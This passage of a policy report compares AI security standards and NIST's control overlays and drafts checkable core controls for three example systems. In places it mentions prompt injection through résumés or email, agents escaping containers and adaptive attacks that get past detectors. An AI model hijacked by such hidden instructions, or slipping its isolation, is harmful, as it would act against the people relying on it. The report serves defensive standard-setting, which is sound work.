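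The audit also can't show that AI frameworks are unusually vague. *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* cites an earlier audit of three digital compliance standards that found 148 issues, slightly more than the 136 in this audit. The totals aren't strictly comparable, because the documents differ in length and purpose. This audit's list of ambiguous passages could help the people who revise these frameworks.

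### How far each document is a baseline

The table compares the security documents.

| Document | Scope | Level of detail | Who must act | Can a third party test it? | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EN 304 223 | AI models and systems meant for real use, including those with deep neural networks | 72 provisions, with few settings | Developers, operators and data custodians | In part; ETSI's own test was still in development in January 2026 | None on its own, but a contract can require it |
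| AI Controls Matrix 1.1 | AI in the cloud | 243 control objectives in the first version | Cloud providers, developers and customers | Yes, through the alliance's scheme | None on its own |
| OWASP AI Exchange | All kinds of AI | Long guide to threats and controls | Whoever chooses to use it | No | None |
| OWASP AI Security Verification Standard | Applications that use AI | Statements to verify, at three levels | Mainly developers | Yes, this is its purpose | None on its own |
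| ISO/IEC 27090 | AI systems in general | Guidance on threats | Organisations that develop or use AI | Not designed for it | None |
| Cyber AI Profile | Organisations that use AI or face attackers who do | Outcomes and priorities | Whoever chooses to use it | Not designed for it | None on its own |
| prEN 18282 | High-risk systems under the AI Act | Technical specifications, in draft | Mainly developers of these systems | Meant to support conformity assessment | Would support a presumption of compliance if the Commission lists it |

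All seven documents share principles, such as protecting a system throughout its life and knowing where its components came from. The AI Exchange, ISO/IEC 27090 and the Cyber AI Profile also contain a great deal of practical advice, but they are baselines only in the sense that they reflect these shared principles.

EN 304 223 is also a baseline in the second sense, a set of shared requirements. For example, its provision on keeping an inventory of AI assets can apply to both a bank and a factory, and each either meets it or doesn't. Anyone who claims that AI security has no baseline therefore has to define "baseline". The AI Controls Matrix supplies shared requirements for AI in the cloud, and prEN 18282 is meant to do so for high-risk systems.

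No document in the table is a baseline in the third sense, with fixed settings and tests for AI-specific attacks on every kind of system. OWASP's verification standard comes closest because it is written for testers, but it covers a narrower range of systems than ETSI's EN 304 223. EN 304 223 has the broadest set of requirements, but it leaves each organisation to choose the attacks, thresholds and pass marks.

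It is also hard to tell how widely organisations follow EN 304 223. Most of the UK's AI security suppliers have heard of it, but that doesn't show how many conform to it. The conformity test is unfinished, so two organisations that both claim to conform may have checked very different things.

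## Why NIST is writing separate control sets for each use

NIST has three baselines for ordinary federal systems. For AI, it decided to write several overlays, each for one kind of AI system or use, and to build them on an existing baseline rather than write a new one. The project is unfinished and behind schedule, but NIST has published enough to show how its method works on a system much like the factory's.

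### The five use cases

On 14 August 2025, NIST (2025) released a concept paper on the overlays that proposed five use cases and asked for comments. NIST now plans to cover them in a series of interagency reports (IRs), with IR 8605 as an overview and four overlays lettered A to D.

| Use case | Planned report | Closest example |
|---|---|---|
| Using and fine-tuning predictive AI | IR 8605A | The factory's failure model |
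| Adapting and using generative AI | IR 8605B | The bank's chatbot |
| Security controls for AI developers | IR 8605C | The company that built the bank's language model |
| Using a single agent | IR 8605D | The office agent |
| Using several agents that work together | IR 8605D | Office agents that pass tasks to one another |

The bank's chatbot fits the generative use case less well than the table suggests. In their presentation *Learn about the New NIST SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI*, Pillitteri and Vassilev (2025) of NIST described this use case as covering a company's internal users, who might summarise documents or analyse data. The language model could run on the company's own computers or someone else's, and could look up the company's documents, web pages or both. A public chatbot has different users, any of whom could be an attacker. Unless NIST has since widened this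 use case, the bank would have to adapt an overlay meant for staff.

The overlay for developers starts instead from NIST's existing guidance on developing generative models securely and its draft on managing the risk of misuse. NIST proposes to link the practices in those documents to controls in SP 800-53, so that developers can use security procedures they already have.

### NIST's reasons for choosing overlays

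NIST expects that the controls for AI systems "will largely be similar to those required for any type of software", according to Pillitteri and Vassilev's slides. Many organisations already use SP 800-53, and they could assess the overlays with NIST's existing assessment guidelines.

The concept paper also states that AI systems "introduce different security challenges than traditional software", as quoted by Cybersecurity Dive. The two statements are compatible. If most controls are the same, a separate AI baseline would largely repeat the existing ones, while an overlay lets NIST specify only what changes.

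Another reason is that existing guidance is too vague. Pillitteri and Vassilev listed a need for guidelines that assessors can apply consistently, and noted that guidelines are often very high-level. Some UK suppliers made a similar complaint about the British code. Specific guidance is easier to write for a predictive model that reads sensors than for AI in general.

None of these reasons implies that a single AI baseline is impossible. NIST already had a procedure for writing overlays and had used it for industrial control systems, so it might have chosen overlays for any new technology. Its choice is therefore better evidence of what a standards body finds practical than of what is possible. NIST's plan also includes a common baseline, the moderate baseline for ordinary IT.

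### The outline for predictive AI, step by step

In January 2026, NIST (2026) issued an annotated outline of the overview and the predictive overlay, for discussion at a workshop on 14 January. NIST started from the assumption that the AI system is moderate-impact and that its owner has already implemented the moderate baseline. The previous September, Pillitteri and Vassilev had assumed only that the organisation had a security programme, had selected and implemented some controls, and had a way to assess them.

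The outline covers two uses of predictive AI, down from four in the concept paper. One is predictive maintenance, in which a model analyses sensor data, predicts failures and automatically creates work orders. The owner later updates the model based on the maintenance the machines actually needed. The other is screening job applicants, in which a model reads résumés, predicts which candidates will succeed and makes the first selection. The employer updates the model after interviews and hires. Both models can run on the owner's computers or in a supplier's cloud. NIST chose these two uses because maintenance uses a company's private data, while résumés come from the public.

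NIST then matches the attacks in its 2025 taxonomy to controls in SP 800-53. In an illustration from September, Pillitteri and Vassilev matched model poisoning to 11 controls, including least privilege, protection of stored information, integrity checks and supply chain controls, though they marked the list as incomplete. NIST wrote all 11 for computer systems in general.

Next, NIST identifies which of the matched controls an organisation with the moderate baseline should already have. Some of these stay in the overlay, including five of the 11 controls that the outline works through as examples. NIST keeps them because an organisation may carry them out without considering the model. For instance, the baseline already requires a record of each system's approved configuration, but the factory's record might list the server and its operating system and omit the model's design, its machine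 learning libraries and the flow of data into it. NIST asks for the record to include them.

The last step in writing the overlay is tailoring, where NIST can change a control's wording, suggest values for its blanks, or rewrite the discussion, the explanatory text that goes with it. In the 11 examples, NIST rewrites every discussion, changes no wording and fills in only one blank, which sets how often to scan for vulnerabilities. It suggests scanning when the system goes into use, after significant changes to the model or its data pipeline, and at intervals the organisation chooses based on its own risk. Two factories could therefore both follow the overlay while one scans every week and the other every year.

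NIST also leaves each organisation to set its own pass marks. In the entry on quality metrics, NIST expects organisations not to deploy a model until it meets the metrics they have defined, which can include resistance to known attacks. The outline is only a sample, and the finished overlay may specify more settings. So far, the outline is more specific than EN 304 223 about where to apply a control, but hardly more specific about how strictly to apply it.

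The outline names another 48 controls that NIST might include, ranging from penetration testing and differential privacy to automatic voltage controls for power equipment. According to the slides for NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Workshop* (2026), staff asked participants whether there was a "magic number" of controls beyond which an overlay becomes overwhelming.

One of the 48 controls restricts inputs to trusted sources and approved formats. The factory could accept readings only from its own sensors. The employer can require a certain file format, but it can't restrict applications to people it trusts, because recruitment is meant to reach people it doesn't know. So even two uses of predictive AI in the same overlay may need different versions of the same control.

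An organisation that uses the overlay would then compare it with its existing controls to find gaps. This can be difficult because, as Pillitteri and Vassilev pointed out, organisations don't apply every control to every part of a system. A company may check the integrity of its software but not of its model files.

### The entry for least privilege

Each control in the outline has an entry with the same fields. This is the one for least privilege, slightly condensed.

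| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Control | AC-06, Least Privilege |
| In the moderate baseline? | Yes |
| Stage of the AI life cycle | Continuous |
| Assumption | The organisation's existing system for managing identities and access may also cover the AI system |
| Tailoring | New discussion; no change to the control's wording and no suggested values |
| Related attacks | NISTAML.011 and NISTAML.013, the taxonomy's codes for model poisoning and data poisoning |

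In the discussion, NIST asks the organisation to work out the minimum access that users, services, models and data pipelines need. It suggests giving separate identities to the training pipeline, the service that runs the model and the monitoring software, each with access only to particular datasets, model files and computing resources.

At the factory, the prediction service could read the sensors but not change the maintenance records, and the training pipeline could read those records but not edit them. An intruder who took over the prediction service could still produce false predictions, but couldn't use its account to poison the data for the next version of the model. With a single shared account, the intruder could do both.

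An assessor could check much of this by looking at the accounts and their permissions. The same check would work for the employer's résumé screener, although the list of datasets would differ. But NIST asks organisations to "consider" the separate identities, so a factory with one shared account might argue that it had followed the overlay.

### What an overlay for the office agent would have to add

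The AC-06 entry mentions AI agents among the machine identities that need minimum access. An office could follow this part now by giving its agent a separate account. The rest of the entry is less useful to the office because NIST expects permissions to change as a system moves from training to deployment and maintenance, whereas the office agent needs different permissions for each request during deployment. An overlay for agents would have to require a way to set permissions for each task, such as having a language model write the policies, as Tsai and Bagdasarian did. It would also have to specify who checks that the method works.

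Unlike the factory's model, which acts for the factory, the office agent acts with the authority of whichever user gave it the task. Its overlay would therefore also need rules for what the agent may do after reading a stranger's text, where it may send information, and which actions its user must confirm. Logs would have to connect each action to the request that led to it, so that an investigator could tell an authorised transfer from a hijacked one.

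Some of the predictive controls would have to change. The office can't restrict the agent's input to trusted sources if the agent is supposed to read outside mail. In its entry on malicious code, NIST recommends checking incoming data for commands, much as programs check for SQL injection. That is reasonable for a model that takes only sensor readings, but much less promising for a language model, which, as David C argues, doesn't separate instructions from data.

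NIST has been collecting material that could fill these gaps. In January 2026, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked the public about threats specific to agents, weaknesses in existing security approaches, and ways to limit and monitor an agent's access, with answers due by 9 March. NIST says the draft attack taxonomy of November 2026 has a separate index of attacks on agents. The overlay method starts from a list of attacks, so IR 8605D could start from this index.

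### The timetable and the missing drafts

NIST has missed two of its own targets. It first aimed to publish a draft overlay for comment early in fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025, according to the project's FAQ. In the January outline, it planned to publish drafts of IR 8605 and IR 8605A by that fiscal year's third quarter, which ended on 30 June 2026. Drafts of the other overlays would follow during 2026 and 2027, and NIST would finish the series in 2027, "pending available resources".

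NIST updated its project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, on 20 October 2026, but the only overlay text there was still the January outline. Neither draft seems to have appeared by early December, and NIST gives no reason on the page for the delay.

The delay isn't good evidence that the approach has failed. NIST had other AI security work in 2026, including the new attack taxonomy and more than 1,400 comments on its Cyber AI Profile, as NIST reported after the January workshop. ETSI finished a standard for all AI systems in less time, but left out many of the details NIST is trying to supply. The delay affects agents most, because their overlay is last in the planned order. An office that installs an agent now will probably have to secure it without a finished NIST overlay until at least 2027.

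### The change of name

Until October 2026, the project was called Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS). NIST renamed it Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS) because of an executive order of 29 September, The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI".

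*Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) explains that the order defines the new term by pointing to the existing legal definition of AI. That definition includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. The new name therefore doesn't limit the overlays to machines more capable than people, which is what "superintelligence" usually means. The factory's failure model is a "super intelligence system" under this definition, however simple it is.

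The scope could still change. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that President Trump also gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition. If a new definition covered only the most capable models, NIST would have to decide whether an overlay for predictive maintenance still belonged in the project. For now, the five use cases are unchanged apart from the new term. NIST hasn't altered its older documents, so anyone looking for the outline has to know both names.

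### Organisations without the moderate baseline

One objection to the method is that it builds on controls many organisations don't have. A small private company may never have looked at NIST's baselines. Participants at the January workshop asked for practical resources, particularly for smaller organisations. The overlays are practical, but many of those organisations would first need to put the underlying controls in place.

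A small company that used only the predictive overlay could miss basic controls. The outline includes an enhancement for preventing outsiders from extracting data through the system's boundary, but not the basic control for protecting that boundary, because NIST assumes it is already in place. The reported incidents suggest that much of the harm comes from missing ordinary controls like this one. NIST's terminology may add to the problem. Its announcement of the concept paper, *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel*, described overlays as "fully-specified sets" of controls, but the predictive overlay is meant to contain only those that address risks specific to predictive AI.

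NIST acknowledges that the assumption is open to question. It asked reviewers for alternatives and said in the outline that it would revisit the matter. At the workshop, it also asked whether the moderate baseline captures the risks of AI systems well enough. It hasn't yet published a decision. NIST also says that the overlays are voluntary and that organisations can choose which suggestions to adopt. This makes the overlays easier to use but weaker as a minimum, because two companies that both "use the overlay" may have adopted different parts of it.

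### Systems that fit several overlays

Many systems belong in more than one of NIST's categories. An employer might screen résumés with a language model, which would be a predictive use of generative AI. If the model also invited the best candidates to interview, it would be an agent. Even NIST's predictive maintenance example does more than predict, because it creates work orders automatically.

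NIST says that organisations using different types of AI can use the overlays together, and that each overlay will have its own controls for the risks of its type. It hasn't explained what to do if two overlays differ on the same control. The outline's section on how to use the overlays is still a placeholder, so NIST may explain this in the draft.

The overlays will probably share many control names. Of the 11 controls that Pillitteri and Vassilev matched to model poisoning in their generative AI example, nine are also among the 59 that NIST has named for the predictive overlay. This suggests that the overlays will differ mainly in the explanations that go with the controls. The example probably overstates the similarity, because poisoning affects both kinds of AI, and a comparison based on prompt injection might show much less. If the finished overlays do share many controls, NIST could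 move those into a common AI baseline and keep the overlays for the rest.

### Categories that may go out of date

The categories could also become obsolete. In 2025, NIST treated single and multiple agents as separate use cases, but by January 2026 it had put them in one planned report. The attack codes in the January outline come from a taxonomy that NIST is preparing to update, and an overlay that uses these codes has to be revised whenever they change.

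Participants at the January workshop also worried that detailed guidance would soon become outdated, so they asked NIST not to make the Cyber AI Profile too specific. The same concern applies to the overlays, but detail is harder to leave out of them, since NIST began the project partly because existing guidance was too general to assess.

NIST plans to revise earlier drafts as it learns from later ones, and to publish the finished overlays in data formats that are easier to use. Because the overlays are separate, NIST could rewrite the one for agents without reopening the one for predictive maintenance, where the technology may change more slowly. NIST is less sure how to handle new risks that no existing control covers. At the workshop, it asked whether to address them in the overlays, in SP 800-53 itself or in companion documents, and how to keep the catalogue stable while AI risks change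 quickly.

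## What a common baseline would have to specify

A common AI baseline would have to specify which attacker to plan for, what counts as a pass and who enforces the rules. Short, widely used baselines already exist for ordinary business IT, consumer devices and payment cards, and their designers had to make the same decisions. The published AI standards leave much of this open.

### Cyber Essentials

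Cyber Essentials, a British certification scheme for ordinary IT, started in 2014 and has five controls: firewalls, secure configuration, software updates, access control and malware protection.

*Cyber Essentials*, a brochure from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains why the list has only five controls. Government analysts had investigated attacks on several large organisations and found that one or more of the five controls would have stopped them. They then chose to plan for one kind of attacker, someone who attacks over the internet with publicly known tools. Other experts suggested many more controls. The analysts considered whether each would make a real difference against that attacker and what it would cost applicants, and decided to keep only the original five.

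The scheme also fixes many of the settings, so an assessor can check them. For example, organisations must install critical updates within 14 days of release. For the basic certificate, an organisation answers questions about its own systems and a certification body reviews the answers. For Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor also tests the systems. Both certificates last a year. The scheme is voluntary, but the government requires a certificate for some contracts, and some companies require one from their suppliers.

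There is fairly good evidence that the five controls work. Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024) cites a 2015 study in which the controls dealt with 99% of the vulnerabilities that an attacker could reach from the internet. It also cites 2022 insurance data in which certified organisations made 80% fewer claims than uncertified ones with the same policy. NCSC's more recent figure is 92% fewer claims.

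The evidence for the certificate itself is weaker, because the organisations that apply may be more careful anyway. Pye Tait Consulting surveyed 606 current or former certificate holders and 516 organisations that had never had one. The holders rated their concern about an attack at 5.8 out of 10, and the others at 3.7. The holders also thought it highly likely that they would have adopted the controls without the scheme. Among those that used the scheme to manage their suppliers' security, only 8% had noticed fewer incidents, while 57% couldn't tell.

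According to The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics*, just over 31,000 of more than 5 million eligible organisations held a certificate in early 2024. Even five controls don't suit everyone, so NCSC has launched an alternative route for large organisations that can't implement some of them. Applicants have to show that other safeguards protect them equally well against common attacks.

### Consumer devices and payment cards

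ETSI's standard for internet-connected consumer devices, EN 303 645, has a similar history to its AI standard. As techUK's *The PSTI Act for Consumer IOT* explains, the British government wrote a code of practice, led the work at ETSI to turn it into a standard, and then put key parts of it into law.

The law contains only three of the standard's 13 main requirements. According to OPSS's *Regulations*, manufacturers may not use universal default or easily guessable passwords. They must also publish how to report security problems and the minimum period for which they will provide security updates. BSI (2024) traces these three duties to four provisions in the standard. Anyone can check most of this by comparing two devices and reading the manufacturer's website.

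Manufacturers declare their own compliance, and the law doesn't require an outside test, according to InterTradeIreland's *Understanding the UK Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act*. The Office for Product Safety and Standards enforces the law and can order recalls. The law firm Cooley puts the maximum fine at £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue. The rules have applied since April 2024, and there is much less evidence of their effect than for Cyber Essentials. In ISMS.online's *Are You Ready for the UK's New IoT Security Act*, the security consultant Alan Blackwell points out that little of the standard became law.

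If lawmakers treated ETSI's AI standard, EN 304 223, in the same way, they would probably choose duties that are easy to check, such as publishing a policy for reporting vulnerabilities, and leave out the provision that systems must withstand adversarial attacks. The result would be a legal baseline for AI, but it would do very little against prompt injection.

The payment-card standard, PCI DSS, is far more detailed. It covers any organisation that stores, processes or transmits card data. Card companies created it in 2004 and enforce it through contracts, so a shop that refuses to comply risks fines or losing the ability to take cards. Large merchants usually need an outside assessor, while smaller ones mostly assess themselves with a questionnaire that depends on how they take payments. A shop that sends its customers to a payment company's page answers far fewer questions than one that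 stores card numbers, which gives shops a reason not to hold the data.

It is harder to show that PCI DSS prevents theft. The retailer Target passed an assessment in September 2013, and about two months later thieves began stealing the details of some 40 million of its customers' cards. The case shows that a company can pass a detailed assessment and still be vulnerable to a large theft, though a single case can't show that the standard is ineffective.

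### Which of these conditions AI systems meet

Each of these baselines protects something that is much the same everywhere, such as an office computer, a device's password or a card number. AI systems also have such parts, including administrators' accounts, servers and model files. But their inputs differ much more, so a common control for inputs would have to be very vague.

Cyber Essentials was designed around one type of attacker, and a baseline for much of an AI system's ordinary IT could use the same one. Many reported AI incidents involved missing ordinary controls. Attackers who target the AI itself have less in common, because each kind of system has a different way in.

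Enforcement is weak so far, since EN 304 223 is voluntary and the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. There is also no insurance data for AI comparable to the data on Cyber Essentials. Insurers may eventually produce some, since at least one company already offers insurance and certification for AI agents.

### How to class AI systems

A baseline needs a rule for deciding which controls apply to which systems. HITRUST, an American certification organisation, asks what type of model the system uses, whether confidential data was used to train the model or supplement its prompts, and whether the model's design and parameters are themselves confidential. Every system gets 27 basic AI requirements. Predictive models get nine more, and generative models get those nine and another five. Confidential data adds three. A confidential model adds two, which seem to duplicate two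 of those three, since the maximum is 44 rather than 46.

The three example systems would come out roughly as follows, if the factory's maintenance records and the office's mail count as confidential.

| System | For the type of model | For confidential data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory's failure model | 36 | 3 | 39 |
| Bank's FAQ chatbot | 41 | 0 | 41 |
| Office agent | 41 | 3 | 44 |

Only three HITRUST requirements differ between the bank's chatbot and the office agent, and they concern encryption, using less data and making the model more robust. The important difference between the systems is that only the office agent can send a file to a stranger. HITRUST has requirements on privileges and on the software that a language model operates, but none of the three questions is about what the system is allowed to do.

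Others would put permitted actions first. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026) summarises the more than 80 substantive comments NIST received on its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). In one, Boston Consulting Group argued that agents shift the security question from what a model can generate to what a system may execute. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that certifies and insures agents, makes a similar point about banks in its *Response to Consultation*, sent to the Financial Stability Board in July 2026. It suggests recording which financial actions an agent can start, how much money it can move, and how long staff would need to reverse a mistake.

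A standard can also class systems by the attackers they can withstand. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024), a report from the research institute RAND on preventing the theft of a model's weights, or parameters, defines five security levels this way. A company at the lowest level can probably stop amateurs, one at the middle level can probably stop criminal gangs and malicious insiders, and one at the highest can probably stop the most capable states even when the theft is a top priority for them. This approach suits theft because better-resourced attackers can do things that amateurs can't, but it suits prompt injection less well because an amateur may succeed with a well-written email.

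The EU AI Act classifies systems mainly by use, which helps determine how much harm a failure could do but not how an attacker could get in. The most informative questions for choosing controls are probably who can write to the system's input and what the system can do without approval. An assessor can answer both by examining the system, and the answers distinguish all three examples.

### A common core with additions

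Most people who have considered the matter seem to want a common core with additions for particular kinds of system. In NIST's official account of the comments, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) report wide agreement that basic security principles still apply to agents but need adapting. According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, the most common position was that NIST should extend its existing frameworks with overlays or profiles for agents. Amazon, Microsoft and several trade associations took this view.

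The core could be large, judging by HITRUST's requirement counts. According to HITRUST's *Up to 44 added requirements*, a company has to combine the AI assessment with an ordinary security assessment. One of the ordinary assessments has 182 requirements.

Simplest kind of AI (fixed rules written by experts): 182 + 27 = 209

Generative AI with confidential data: 182 + 44 = 226

Share of the larger set that also applies to the simplest AI: 209 ÷ 226 ≈ 92%

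This is strong evidence that a common set of requirements is practical, but weaker evidence about how well those requirements protect systems, because a rule on training staff counts equally with a rule on what an agent may do.

Some additions could apply to a whole class of systems, such as agents. Perplexity, CrowdStrike and others told NIST that an agent needs at least one layer of enforcement outside the model, in an ordinary program that applies its rules the same way every time. They didn't want to rely on a model to refuse, and cited research in which attackers who adapted to a defence got past it more than 90% of the time. Every agent could have such a program, although the rules would vary with the task.

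Other additions would apply to narrower groups. *Setting the standard for agentic development* (2026), which the coding company Lovable wrote with AIUC, argues that coding agents bring a new kind of risk because they produce working software, whereas a traditional chatbot produces text for a person to read. A control that checks generated code for known flaws would make sense for Lovable but not for the bank's chatbot.

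The baseline would also have to specify how strong each control must be. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, recommended isolating agents in virtual machines instead of containers. Programs in separate containers share the core of the operating system, so a flaw in that core can let an agent escape its container. If the baseline required only "isolation", a company could meet the requirement with either method.

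### Tests with stated error rates

AIUC argues that an assessor should test the system as the deployer has set it up, because a test of the underlying model can't show whether that system is under control. It also argues that the report should include the criteria for passing, the limits of the test and the remaining risks. The deployer would then decide whether to accept those risks.

AIUC's own certificate, AIUC-1, follows this approach to some extent. Its July 2026 version requires outside experts to test an agent at least every three months for harmful answers, answers outside its job, invented facts and misuse of the software it operates. They also test for risks that the customer has defined, so the bank could ask them to test for wrong answers about fees. But AIUC-1 also requires an input filter and sets no minimum detection rate for it, so a weak filter might meet the requirement.

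HITRUST has a numerical pass mark, but it applies to how well a company has put the requirements into practice. HITRUST (2024) awards the certificate if the average score across the AI requirements is at least 83 or 62, depending on the type of assessment. An average can hide a serious gap: with a pass mark of 83, the bank could score zero on one of its 41 requirements and still pass if the other 40 averaged just over 85.

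A stated error rate also needs a large enough test. Suppose a detector wrongly flags a share p of harmless messages. The chance that it flags none of n messages, if they are independent of one another, is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below p after a test with no errors, the tester needs

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≈ 3 ÷ p

| Error rate to rule out | Error-free trials needed |
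|---|---|
| 1% | About 300 |
| 0.1% | About 3,000 |
| 0.001% | About 300,000 |

Researchers at Princeton told NIST that critical infrastructure needs agents that are 99.9% to 99.999% reliable, which corresponds to the last two rows. An office could collect 3,000 harmless emails in a few days. Running 300,000 realistic trials of an agent that controls equipment would be far harder, and the operator would have to repeat many of them whenever the model changed.

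The formula works for harmless messages, because past mail is a reasonable sample of future mail, but not for attacks, because an attacker can search for a message that gets through. A detection rate therefore describes only the attacks in the test, so a standard should require testers to name the set of attacks they used. It should also require some testing by people who can see how the defence responds and adjust their attacks.

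### Duties of developers and deployers

When one company builds a model and another deploys it, a baseline has to specify which company is responsible for each control. HITRUST has done this for all 44 of its requirements. A deployer can rely entirely on its AI supplier for four of them, and partly for another 21, if the supplier has been through HITRUST's assessment and takes part in its sharing scheme. For example, the supplier may be wholly responsible for restricting access to the model, while both companies log inputs and outputs in their own parts of the system. The deployer alone has to design the application so that a person can intervene.

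The Cloud Security Alliance writes separate guidance for each role. Its *Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers*, written for organisations that use other companies' AI, requires an independent audit at least once a year.

Dividing duties can leave gaps. HITRUST certifies organisations that build AI into their own systems, but not those that only use someone else's AI system. Its example is a job website whose staff upload résumés to a chatbot by hand and ask which candidates should proceed. The website can't get the certificate, though it could if its software sent the résumés to the same model automatically. Hidden instructions in a résumé could mislead the model in either case, so a common baseline would need some duties for organisations that only use AI.

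A supplier's certificate also can't cover everything its customers do. Even if the office agent's supplier has an excellent certificate, the office can still give the agent access to every file in the company. AIUC wants financial regulators to state that such certificates don't by themselves show that a bank has configured a system properly.

### Conformity assessment and revision

The organisation that writes a standard may have a financial interest in the results. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* points out that AIUC writes its standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that a certificate makes possible. Zeltser compares this to credit rating agencies, which took payment from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money on claims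 if they certified unsafe agents. That incentive is real, but its strength depends on how much insurance they sell and how much of the loss they would bear.

AIUC leaves part of the assessment to outside auditors, who examine a company's policies and controls. BSI offers this service as its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. But the company chooses its auditor, and Zeltser notes that auditors compete for repeat business. The company also chooses which agent to certify, and AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent". A buyer therefore has to check whether the certificate covers the agent, model version and connections it will use.

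Certificates also go out of date as systems change, and HITRUST's last for one or two years, depending on the type of assessment. AIUC recommends that financial institutions reassess the affected parts of a system after a material change, such as a new model, a new source of data, wider permissions or a serious incident. A baseline could set the same triggers for everyone, because an assessor can check the records for each one.

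The standard itself needs a timetable for revision. HITRUST warns that its number of AI requirements may change, and AIUC merged two of its requirements into others early in 2026. Frequent revision keeps a standard current, but two certificates issued a few months apart may then cover different requirements. AIUC addresses this by recording which version of the criteria the assessor used.

### A common format for results

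Buyers can't compare tools if each vendor reports something different. A useful test report would give the product and its version, the settings, the collection of attacks, and how many attacks and how many harmless items the tool flagged. Liu's experiments showed that the settings can determine whether a detector is usable.

In comments to NIST, several organizations asked for parts of such a system. Google wanted benchmarks made for agents. Lockheed Martin and the AI Policy Network wanted a public database of AI vulnerabilities like CVE, which gives each known software flaw its own number. Others warned that standards for logging are still underdeveloped. Anthropic and Microsoft said that the government's existing definitions of an incident don't fit an agent that causes harm while using authorized access.

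AIUC suggests recording what an agent did, including the material it retrieved, the software it operated, the permissions it used and any approvals from people. It advises against treating the model's written reasoning as proof, because that reasoning may not match how the model reached its decision. AIUC would leave machine-readable reports optional, which is easier for small companies, but anyone comparing many products would have to copy the figures by hand.

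### Arguments for and against one auditable standard

Elad Schulman, chief executive of the AI security vendor Lasso Security, argues for a universal standard in SC Media's *Why existing AI security standards fall short*. He says companies can't show they followed best practice when nobody agrees what it is, and teams in the same company may follow different frameworks. He wants controls that an auditor can check, independent certification and enough flexibility for different uses, and he sees inertia as the only real obstacle.

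Lack of effort may explain some of the delay, but the experiments on detectors suggest a technical obstacle too. For attacks on a model's input, it is very hard to write controls that are both specific enough to audit and flexible enough for every use. Schulman's argument about the benefits of clear rules is better supported. In the UK survey of AI security suppliers, 51% told DSIT that legislation would encourage them to offer more services.

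Many trade associations asked NIST for voluntary guidance that doesn't prescribe particular controls. This is unsurprising, since their members would bear the costs, but some of the reasons are good. ACT, which represents app developers, warned that guidance written for the largest companies could shut out small ones. Several companies want NIST to adopt their own methods of identifying agents, and Wallsten and Oh Lam worry that whichever method it chose would have a lasting advantage. They also doubt that voluntary guidance stays voluntary, since courts, insurers and government buyers tend to adopt it.

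Box-ticking is a risk with any certificate. Zeltser warns that documents alone can satisfy some of AIUC-1's requirements, especially those that depend on judgement. Cyber Essentials avoids some of this by prescribing specific settings, but one large employer told Pye Tait that the scheme was "very black and white" and that it preferred a more flexible standard.

The concern that a fixed list would become outdated applies most to controls that try to recognise attacks. A list of approved detectors from 2024 would be nearly useless now. Controls that limit access stay useful much longer, and Cyber Essentials has kept the same five controls since 2014. A sensible compromise is to fix the settings for access, updates and records, but only the testing method for everything that depends on what the system reads.

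### An illustration for the three example systems

The following draft illustrates how that compromise would apply to the factory, the bank and the office. Nobody has tested it, and most of the numbers are round figures chosen to show what a checkable control looks like. The core would apply to all three settings.

| Core control | Fixed setting | How an assessor checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Secure login | A second factor for everyone who can change the model, its data or its settings | Try to log in with a password alone |
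| Updates | Critical updates installed within 14 days | Compare installed versions with release dates |
| Model files | Only formats that hold no loading instructions, with a hash that matches the developer's | Inspect the files and recalculate the hash |
| Separate account | The AI system has its own account, with access only to listed data and software | Compare the account's permissions with the list |
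| Inventory | Model version, data sources and connections, corrected within a week of any change | Compare the inventory with the running system |
| Logs | Inputs, outputs and actions, kept for a year, with a list of who may read them | Choose 20 events and trace them |
| Shutdown | Staff can stop the system within 15 minutes and rehearse this every year | Watch a rehearsal |
| Retesting | Before launch, and after any change to the model, data sources or permissions | Compare test dates with the inventory |

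The bank's language model runs on its developer's computers, so the developer would have to provide the evidence about the model files. The factory may be unable to update some equipment within 14 days without stopping production. It would need an alternative like the one in Cyber Essentials, perhaps disconnecting that equipment from other networks until the next planned shutdown.

The additions depend on four questions about the system.

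| Question | Factory | Bank | Office | Addition if the answer is yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the deployer train the model on its own records? | Yes | No | No | The account that runs the model can't change those records, and staff compare each new version with the old one on a fixed set of past cases |
| Does the model read physical sensors? | Yes | No | No | The system rejects readings outside each sensor's limits or inconsistent with related sensors, and testers try altered recordings |
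| Can outsiders write text that the model reads? | No | Yes | Yes | Every three months, testers use a named collection of attacks, adapt some to the system, and measure false alarms on at least 3,000 of the deployer's own harmless items |
| Can the system act without a person's approval? | No | No | Yes | A program outside the model checks each action against the current task, and the user approves any message to a new outside address |

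Each deployer would still set its own pass marks and publish them with the results. If the bank's chatbot gets 500 harmless questions a day, a false-positive rate of 1% would mean asking about five customers a day to rephrase, which the bank could probably accept. For the office agent, the same rate would mean about 100 interruptions a day, as in the earlier example. The office might insist on 0.1%, or about 10 interruptions a day, but more attacks would then get past the detector. That would be acceptable only if the program that checks the agent's actions worked well.

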